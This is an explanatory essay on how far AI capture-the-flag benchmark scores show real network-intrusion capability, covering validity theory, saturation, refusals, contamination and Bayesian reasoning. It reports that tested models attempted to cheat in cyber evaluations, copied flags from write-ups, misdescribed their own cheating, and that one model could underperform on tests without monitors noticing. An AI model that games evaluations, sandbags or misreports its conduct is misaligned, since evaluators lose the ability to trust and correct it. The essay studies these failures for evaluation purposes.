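# Capture-the-flag results as evidence of real intrusion capability

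## What capture-the-flag tests measure and what a real intrusion involves

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the player looks for a deliberate weakness in a program, website or message, and proves success by submitting a hidden string of text, the flag. The first widely recognised contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. Universities, companies and military academies have since used CTFs for teaching and recruitment, and AI researchers began using them to test language models in 2023. The models' scores have risen very quickly, and safety teams, governments and journalists now treat them as evidence of whether an AI system could carry out an intrusion, that is, enter an organisation's network without permission and pursue some objective inside it. CTFs and intrusions draw on many of the same skills, but they are quite different activities.

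### One challenge, from task to flag

Imagine a beginner's puzzle in cryptography. The task text reads: "A colleague says this note is safe to leave on the printer. Is it? The answer has the form flag{...}." The attached file holds one line:

`synt{ebgngvba_vf_abg_rapelcgvba}`

The braces are already where the task text puts them, so the four letters before the first brace should spell "flag". S stands for F, Y for L, N for A and T for G, and each pair is thirteen places apart in the alphabet. The author has shifted every letter by thirteen, a very old method that is easy to break. Shifting the letters back gives `flag{rotation_is_not_encryption}`. The player pastes that into the scoring page, where a program compares it with the stored answer and awards the points.

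In a harder challenge, the player might get a compiled program without its source code, or a website with a subtle flaw in its login, and might need a whole working day. The player still knows from the outset that a weakness exists, roughly where it is and what success will look like. The player loses only time if an attempt fails, and nobody is trying to stop it. These conditions are a large part of what makes CTFs attractive as tests. Marking needs no judgement, and a tester can repeat the same challenge a hundred times and compare the results of different models.

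The printer puzzle belongs to the jeopardy format, in which players pick separate challenges from a board and earn points for each. In an attack-defence contest, teams face opponents. Every team receives the same set of vulnerable services and has to keep its own copy running and patched while stealing flags from the others. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines for practising or testing attack and defence, where one discovery has to lead to the next. Range designers sometimes plant flags to mark progress, so people occasionally classify ranges as CTFs too. The AI benchmarks with "CTF" in their names use the jeopardy format. Jeopardy challenges generally lean towards technical subjects such as cryptography and network security, and give comparatively little space to deceiving people.

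### A company network

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a manufacturer with 400 employees. The attacker has no task text or attached file, and doesn't know which machines the firm owns, what software they run, or whether the records are stored on site or with a cloud provider. An unpatched server or a password an employee reused might offer a way in. There may also be no way in within the attacker's means and patience, and no organiser will tell them if that is the case.

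An attacker who wants a firm's customer records and has taken over one employee's laptop almost certainly won't find them there. The attacker must work out what the employee's account can open, which other machines the laptop can reach, and which of those are worth pursuing. Most of these steps leave traces in logs. The firm may also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records suspicious behaviour, raises alerts and can block the activity. The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors them and responds to incidents. An analyst there may cut the laptop off from the network, and the attacker then has to start again while the firm is alert. Meanwhile, people log on and off, an administrator restarts a server for unrelated reasons, and a long-forgotten test machine sends out misleading signals.

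The UK government's AI Security Institute pointed out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts weeks.

The security lab Irregular made much the same distinction in late 2025. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* contrasted a well-bounded puzzle with work in an open-ended, uncertain environment, where the attacker has to sustain a plan over thousands of interactions, remember the layout of the network and recover from dead ends. Irregular judged the models of the day good at individual commands and poor at nearly everything the open-ended work requires. That judgment is now outdated. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had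 compromised a simulated company network without any planted path, meaning a route to the objective that the designers put there on purpose. The distinction itself holds up much better. A model that solves a CTF has demonstrated only the bounded kind of work, though it may well be able to do both.

### How the contests became AI benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. To play a CTF, it needs software that repeatedly passes its text to a computer as commands and feeds back the results, until the model submits a flag or runs out of budget. A model working towards a goal in such a loop is called an agent. The software around it, which supplies tools, memory and instructions, is called the scaffold.

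Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, describe a typical arrangement. Their agent gets a command line, the Python programming language and a tool for submitting answers. It may submit three answers per challenge and spend up to a fixed sum on computation, $2.10 in most runs. They run every challenge three times and average the results. On the printer puzzle, such an agent would open the file, write a line or two of code to shift the letters, and submit the answer.

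The scaffold can make a real difference to the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with data up to October 2025, describes how two weeks of concentrated work on one agent's tools, instructions and structure raised its success rate on a development set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with the same underlying model. A CTF score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

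InterCode-CTF appeared in 2023 and NYU CTF Bench in 2024. OpenAI has reported results on a filtered subset of the NYU set, mostly at its hardest, "professional" tier. Cybench, also from 2024, became the usual public benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, chosen to be recent and to cover a wide range of difficulty. Kassianik and colleagues used a version with 39 tasks. According to Irregular, the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and most models scored below 25% until the end of 2024.

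AISI built its own suite, which now has 96 tasks, and sorted the tasks by how much experience a human would typically need to solve them. For comparisons over time it uses a subset of 70, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the breakdown:

| Tier | Human experience typically needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
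| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The label "expert" describes the difficulty of a self-contained task in an area such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or web exploitation. Solving such a task doesn't show that a model has the other skills a person learns in ten years on the job. The expert subset also has only eight tasks, so each one moves the average by 12.5 points.

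In late 2023 the best models completed less than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks. Two years later they completed about half, and during 2025 AISI first saw a model complete an expert task.

### Scores near the ceiling

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs per task and gave each run a token budget of 50 million. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how much work the model can do in a run.

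The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher success rates on the same suite, with tasks sorted by how long a human expert would take. Six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that cap, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted it. These results are compatible with the earlier 73%, because AISI had by then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and a task's length is a different measure from its tier. But six tasks is a small sample, and most of the human times are estimates.

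AISI keeps the low cap because without it, models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer rank them, just as a times tables test can't separate two pupils who both get full marks but are years apart in mathematics. A saturated benchmark still supports the modest claim that these models can do this sort of task. Epoch AI explains that saturation can also set in below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that even a perfect player would fail or pass only by luck.

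Cybench had reached that point by July 2026. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model whose parameters anyone can download, scored 86.4%. GPT-5.5 failed about 7 of its 117 runs, and the researchers counted 7 failed runs as refusals, in which the model or its provider's filter declined the task. Refusals therefore seem to account for all or nearly all of its failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, scored only 9.4% because 106 of its 117 runs were refusals. It solved the challenge in all 11 of the other runs, though it may have agreed mostly to the easier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every run and scored zero. Ranking these models by Cybench score would put two of the strongest at the bottom.

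The ceiling has already caused confusion in public debate. When GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests in spring 2026, sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found two causes for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and scores on many of the benchmarks were so close to the maximum that a better model had little room to score higher. Newer tests showed a gap again, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks.

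Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench as unsaturated in June 2026, but within months OpenAI reported a perfect score for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the benchmark's material before, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported more generally that tests meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months", a line quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

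Some tests still separate the leading models. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any of the seven in the top tier. Socket sells security products and is passing on Irregular's figures, so they deserve a little caution. If they are right, models still have plenty of room to improve beyond the CTFs that made headlines in April.

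### Who acts on the scores

Developers use test results when making release decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra would reach the highest cyber level in its safety policy. It confirmed that level at the launch in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) gives the level as the reason for much stronger protections against misuse. Governments also run tests. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, using ExploitBench among other measures, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

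Network defenders perhaps have the hardest task, because they see the headline number and must decide what to buy, patch or switch off. After the result on AISI's simulated network in December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He also warned them not to take the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both points apply more strongly to a CTF score, which comes from a much simpler setting.

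A reader who takes a score of 73% on expert tasks to mean a 73% chance of breaking into a bank will waste money and may do harm. A developer may withhold a model that defenders could have used to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A company may buy protection against an exotic AI attacker while putting off routine updates. If a few such warnings pass without a disaster, people will stop listening to them.

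The opposite mistake is to dismiss the scores as results from a game, or to take Fable 5's zero for inability. The harm from that can be permanent, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer cannot recall the model. In July AISI put the best such open model four to seven months behind the closed frontier on its cyber tests. Defenders who dismiss a closed model's score lose some of that time to prepare before an open model matches it.

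## Stating the claim that a score is meant to support

A security manager who reads "73% on expert tasks" as a 73% chance of a break-in is making a claim that the score doesn't support. Schools, employers and licensing boards have made the same kind of mistake with test scores for generations, and test designers have found a fairly good way to catch it.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

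Validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself, whether that test is a CTF benchmark or a school exam. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, credits this view to the theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, and testing specialists have mostly stopped calling tests themselves valid. The same mathematics exam might be good evidence that a pupil can cope with next year's course but poor evidence that her teacher deserves a bonus.

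The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also tells testers not to call a test valid without specifying how its scores will be interpreted and used. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published the *Standards* together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

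In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this idea to machine learning with the formula M ∧ A → I, where M is the measured score, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. They recommend stating the conclusion exactly, listing the assumptions that would make it follow from the score, gathering evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

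Their example of narrowing a claim is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures for testing image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the models that had done better on the original test still did better on the new one. ImageNet scores were therefore much better evidence of which model was ahead than of how often a model would be right elsewhere. The same may well be true of CTF scores, at least until models reach the maximum score.

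### From a flag to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, divides the reasoning into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that covers medical simulation, explains these steps in plain terms. An examiner scores a trainee's performance. The examiner then assumes that the score reflects how the trainee does in test settings, assumes that it also reflects how the trainee does in real life, and finally acts on it.

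In a CTF, a matching string is taken to show that the agent solved the challenge. Marking errors are rare, but an agent can sometimes reach the goal in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case from ExploitBench in which the model received the description and patch of one known flaw and failed to build a working attack from it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program, which earns full credit under the benchmark's rules. That credit is fair if the claim is that Astra can take control of this particular outdated program, but the run counts as a failure if the claim is that Astra can turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack.

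Generalisation extends the score to other challenges of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that would secure it: the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from one population, and there are enough of them. CTF designers choose tasks for variety and difficulty rather than at random, and AISI's comparison set has only eight expert tasks. Even if all three conditions were met, the score would support a conclusion only about other CTF challenges.

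Extrapolation extends the claim from the test to the real world, and for a CTF score it is the largest of the four inferences. Content could support it, if a CTF required the same steps as an intrusion, and so could results, if agents with higher CTF scores got further in real networks. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback*, another paper from medical education, defines extrapolation as the extent to which test performance predicts real performance. By that definition, similarity between the tasks is only a reason to expect a correlation, and researchers still have to test for it.

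The decision inference goes from what a model can probably do to what someone should do about it, and it depends on how much harm a wrong decision would cause. A developer might sensibly add monitoring if there is a one-in-five chance that a model can take over well-defended networks, but a hospital considering disconnecting its systems from the internet would want a much higher probability before doing so.

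Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of such an argument can't make up for weakness in another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, audits benchmark scores along his lines. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside measures, but scoring failed because six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the check worked differently for models from different years. That pattern, which the correlation alone would not reveal, would be expected if newer models had already been exposed to some of the questions.

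An argument can fail even when each step has good evidence, because the steps may not connect. Reynolds points out that separate studies can use the same word for different things, and that evidence for each step doesn't automatically support the combined argument. In his legal example, vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

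In arguments about hacking, "the model" can refer to different models used under different conditions. A CTF result may come from a model with its safeguards off and a generous budget, while a report of a real intrusion may involve an older model and a criminal who picked the victims himself. Even if both reports are accurate, they are not evidence, separately or together, that the tested model can break into companies alone.

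### A ladder of claims

The sentence "this model can hack" could mean any of the following, in rising order of strength.

| Claim | What the model can do | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated flaws | Exploit a weakness in a single program, website or machine that the tester supplies | CTF challenges |
| Weak network | Take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access | A simple cyber range |
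| Hardened network | Take over a network whose owner has patched it and configured it carefully | A hardened range |
| Outside and undetected | Enter a hardened network without any initial access and reach the objective before anyone notices | A test on a realistic network with active defenders |
| Chosen targets | Do this repeatedly, against organisations the attacker picked in advance | Many such tests on varied networks |

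Evidence for a stronger claim generally supports the weaker ones too, but the reverse is rarely true. AISI's 73% result is direct evidence for the claim about isolated flaws and only indirect evidence for the claims in the rows below it. When Peter Haigh warned about AISI's range result, he was in effect telling defenders not to infer the last two claims from it.

Repeated success against chosen targets requires a higher success rate than opportunistic attacks do. Suppose an agent gets into one in twenty of the hardened networks it tries. An attacker willing to rob any firm can send it against a thousand and expect about fifty successes, but an attacker who wants one particular manufacturer's plans will probably get nothing from a single attempt.

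The ladder ranks claims by how much evidence they need, not by how much harm the claimed capability could do. Many clinics, schools and small firms have weakly defended networks, so a model that can take over only those could still do a lot of damage.

### What the Critical label covers

A model can reach Critical, the top cyber level in OpenAI's safety policy, in either of two ways. The first is to find and build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a method of taking advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal.

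The exploit condition is an extreme version of the claim about isolated flaws. It involves unknown flaws in well-protected software, which puts it far beyond an ordinary CTF, but a model could meet it without moving from one machine to another. The attack condition is much higher on the ladder, between taking over a hardened network and doing so from outside undetected. "End-to-end" suggests that the model starts outside, but the wording doesn't require it to avoid detection or to succeed reliably against any target an attacker chooses.

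Either condition is enough, so the label alone doesn't show which one a model has met. When OpenAI applied it to Astra on 1 September 2026, the company said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without anyone directing it. This description closely matches the exploit condition.

Most of OpenAI's evidence also concerns exploits. The company had retired its internal CTF set, which it used for the level below, because models had saturated it. It ran several harder automated tests in addition to ExploitBench and the fresh set of flaws it built as a check. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandbox Bench has 22 CTF-style challenges on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all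 but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

The most persuasive evidence came from laboratory tests on widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account.

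This is strong evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits on its own against some hardened software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so across "many" systems and "all severity levels", because it comes from one browser, one operating system and some smaller targets. Irregular's outside testers also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The laboratory tests provide much less evidence for the attack condition. The browser attack starts when the browser opens a file and ends with commands running on one computer. The operating-system attack starts with an account already on the machine. Astra didn't have to choose a victim, find its way through an unfamiliar company's network or avoid a security team.

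OpenAI's decision may still have been right, because it is sensible to strengthen safeguards against a threat that is only likely. Someone who cites the Critical label as proof that Astra can break into any well-run company is making a different claim, which needs different evidence.

### Arguing from success and from failure

In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, and it had not yet gathered enough evidence to argue that Astra had it. In an ability argument, a pass is evidence that the model can carry out a real intrusion, while in an inability argument, a failure is evidence that it can't. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) frames the inability claim more broadly, as the claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

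*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for cyber in some detail. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear energy already use them.

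In the template, a developer first describes the ways a model could contribute to harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. In one example, a technically able person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice could. The developer tests the easiest of these scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help there is unlikely to help with harder ones. CTF challenges serve as a proxy for the real task, and the developer bases the pass mark on what people at different skill levels can do. If the model scores below the mark, the developer concludes that it can't give the attacker that much help.

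The conclusion follows only if several premises hold:

- The developer has identified the easiest scenarios that lead to serious harm.
- A model that fails the CTFs would also fail at the real task.
- The pass mark corresponds to a real difference in skill.
- The testers drew out as much ability as the attacker could.
- The model was not holding back.

Goemans and colleagues also describe how these premises can fail. A developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly, and skills that look weak when tested separately may amount to more in combination. A state may have private data that would let it train the model to a higher level than the testers reached. Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be capable of holding back on tests. OpenAI now reports that Astra can underperform on a test when instructed to, without alerting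 even monitors built to detect this. Developers therefore now need evidence that a model is not holding back, a premise they could once more or less assume.

Social scientists faced the same difficulty in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Teams submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using 15 years of interviews, and the best score on any outcome was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that these scores would show that lives are unpredictable only if the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey had recorded what matters. A low CTF score may likewise reflect the limits of the model or of the attempt.

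An argument that a model has an ability doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried to draw it out, because once the model has succeeded, it doesn't matter whether a better prompt would have helped. The argument does require that the agent solved the task itself and that the task contained the main difficulties of the real one. Any help the agent had in the test, such as source code or the knowledge that a flaw exists, must be help that a real attacker would also have. If the claim is about reliability, the agent must succeed repeatedly.

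CTF results are usually better evidence that a model can't carry out a real intrusion than that it can, because CTFs are easier than intrusions in most respects. A model that fails an easier task is unlikely to manage a harder one, but success on the easier task shows very little about the harder one. Failure can also mislead, because some CTFs are harder than anything an intruder has to do. A model could fail an expert cryptography puzzle and still get into a company with a password that an employee reused.

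### How far a score should move a belief

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Here is an example of how that might work, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the field ability in question, say taking over a hardened network. She believes that a model with this ability would get a high CTF score with probability 0.95. A model without it would still get a high score with probability 0.6, because many models are good at puzzles and poor at networks. Out of 1,000 such models, she would expect:

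| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the field ability | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Lacks it | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| All models | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Of the 670 models with high scores, 190 have the ability, so a high score raises her belief from 20% to 28%. Of the 330 with low scores, only 10 have it, so a low score cuts her belief to 3%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the high score, this is 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 1.6 gives odds of about 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 28% again. For the low score, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.4, or one eighth. A low score is therefore eight times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, which makes it strong evidence against the claim.

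The ratio depends on the claim, just as validity does. Suppose the analyst asks instead whether the model can exploit isolated flaws. She again starts at 20%, and a model that couldn't exploit them would score high only 5% of the time. The same high score now raises her estimate to 83%.

As models improve at puzzles and the test saturates, those without the field ability pass nearly as often as those with it, so the ratio for a high score approaches 1. If the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.97, the ratio is 1.02, and a high score raises the analyst's estimate only from 20% to 20.3%. Cybench must be close to this point for the stronger claims, given how well even a cheap open model now does on it.

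Refusals instead make a low score weaker evidence. With the original numbers, if refusals turn a fifth of all would-be high scores into low ones, a high score still raises the analyst's belief to 28%, but a low score lowers it only to 10%, because some capable models now score low. Weak elicitation can have a similar effect.

The problem gets worse if the more capable models refuse more often. If refusals turn 60% of the capable models' high scores into low ones, but only 10% of the other models', a low score raises her belief to 25% and a high score lowers it to 15%. The refusals on Cybench in July came close to this pattern.

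A high score on a second CTF suite adds less evidence than an independent result would. If the two results were independent, two high scores would raise the analyst's probability that the model has the field ability from 20% to 39%. But the suites leave out much the same parts of an intrusion, so a model that passed the first without the field ability will probably pass the second for the same reasons.

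She would learn far more from a test that models without the ability rarely pass, even if many capable models also failed it. Suppose half of the capable models pass and only 2% of the others do. A pass would then raise her estimate of the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 86%, while a failure would lower it only to 11%.

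## Checking that a score was earned and how precise it is

The analyst assumed that a high score meant the model had solved most of the challenges. But a model that memorized the flag in training, found it on the internet or read it from a file the designers forgot to remove gets the same points as one that solved the challenge. Even a score earned by solving challenges may come from so few runs that it is consistent with very different success rates.

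### Answers in training data and online

After a CTF ends, players publish write-ups explaining how they solved the challenges, often with the flag at the end. AI benchmarks mostly reuse old contest challenges, so these write-ups can contaminate a test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes training-data contamination, where a model learned from the benchmark material, from solution contamination, where an agent gets hold of the answer during the test.

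Reading write-ups can also teach a model real technique. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a training set of 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. After training on it, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 13.1 percentage points higher across three CTF benchmarks. Such a gain is evidence of skill only if the developers kept the test challenges out of the training set, and the field has no standard procedure for doing that.

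The cleanest check is to use challenges that didn't exist when the model was trained. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live contests during 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder contests. When the researchers told the agent not to use anything it already knew about the old challenges, its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This isn't conclusive either, because a model can't forget on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. The models were old, such as GPT-4.1, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

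Solution contamination is easier to prove because it leaves a record. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 instances of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source.

Known cases are much rarer on Cybench. CAISI searched its old logs and found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve challenges three times and OpenAI's o3 had done so once. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up at CAISI, report that such solves make up at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, so removing the known ones would hardly change a score.

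Corrections for memorisation have been larger, or at least less transparent. Irregular notes on its chart of Cybench scores that some older models' scores were lowered because of contamination, but it doesn't give the amounts. Lowering only the older scores makes the climb from 10% to 82% look steeper, so anyone quoting that trend should ask whether the newer scores were checked the same way.

Contamination can't explain the whole rise in scores, though. Irregular also tests models on challenges whose designs it keeps private, so published write-ups can't account for gains there. Success on the hard private challenges still rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, partly because of better scaffolds.

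### How often models try to cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models had tried to take shortcuts in its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and all five tried to. The rates are in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

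| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These percentages count attempts to cheat, most of which may have achieved nothing, so they shouldn't be subtracted from the models' scores. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no case in which a model cheated successfully and the result still counted. However, the true rates may be higher, because AISI searched the logs with another language model, which can miss things. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how developers trained them.

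Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently report what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often presented a forbidden action as an allowed one. Their written reasoning was not much more help. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

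An auditor needs the record of what the agent did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several language models review each transcript and having people check the models' findings. CAISI's reviewing models raised many false alarms on CTFs, where designers hide flags in many different places, until staff gave the models the intended solutions.

### When a shortcut shows real skill

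A shortcut inflates a score if it wouldn't be available against a real target, or if it bypasses the ability named in the claim. Copying a flag from a write-up does both, since companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their own networks and copying an answer doesn't require that ability.

Attackers ordinarily use the internet to read software documentation and download tools, so a test that forbids this may understate what a model could do for them. CAISI now lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit approved sites. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack servers through known flaws, CAISI lets them download the target's source code but not published attack code. Banning published attack code makes sense when testing whether a model can write an attack, but it is artificial when testing whether the model can break in, because a criminal would use somebody else's code.

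In CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the server by overwhelming it instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring program accepted the crash. Hamin and Edelman found that cheating of this kind accounted for successes in at least 4.8% of the logs. These runs are a borderline case because they show that a model can knock a poorly protected server offline, but not that it can exploit a particular flaw.

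An agent may also attack the test infrastructure, as one did at AISI when a faulty task had no legitimate solution. A successful attack would take real hacking skill, possibly more than the challenge itself. The evaluator should mark the challenge as failed but report the attack separately, because it is evidence about the model.

### How six models reached 1,056 flags

A correct flag with no sign of cheating does not prove that the agent attacked anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, with a cost limit of $3 per attempt. For each of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, the researchers' software found where the flag first appeared in the log and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before that point.

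In 72.9% of cases, the agent had run something that produced the flag. In another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag by reasoning alone, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of those cases the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it, while 17 involved memory or an outside lookup, so careless challenge design was a far bigger problem here than contamination.

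Counting only executed attacks lowers the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This rule seems too strict, because a model that decoded the printer puzzle by reasoning alone would lose its points despite doing exactly what the puzzle asked. If derivations also count, the average reduction is about 12 points. The strict rule also changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Since every model lost a similar amount, the models that changed places probably had similar scores already.

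A single flag can be very misleading. All six models recovered the flag for Cybench's `robust_cbc` challenge without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. The first human team to solve the challenge took almost 25 hours. Cybench's leaderboard lists the hardest task each model has solved, measured by the first human solve time, so this one flag would make all six models look exceptionally capable.

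Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31.0%, while CTFTiny, a small set of challenges, had 8.6%. Taking 31% off every published Cybench score would be a mistake, because something in this study's set-up probably limited the agents. The median model recovered flags in only 36% of its Cybench runs, whereas Kassianik and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 94.1% with a smaller budget. In one run, Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, so it found the organisers' write-up and copied the flag from it. OpenAI's o1 had solved the same challenge in all ten attempts when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it, so Opus 4.8 could very likely have solved it without the write-up. A broken connection raises the share of shortcuts because it prevents real solves but still allows lookups.

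The classification is fairly accurate. Security researchers who re-judged 92 cases without seeing the software's verdicts agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags without a demonstrated attack. On very easy challenges, even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut, because the solution may only require reading the right file.

### Credit for getting part of the way

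Pass-or-fail scoring also gives the same zero to an agent that got stuck at the last step and one that never found the target. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark meant to capture this difference. It has ten challenges, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers used public write-ups to divide each solution into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with at most 60 actions per run.

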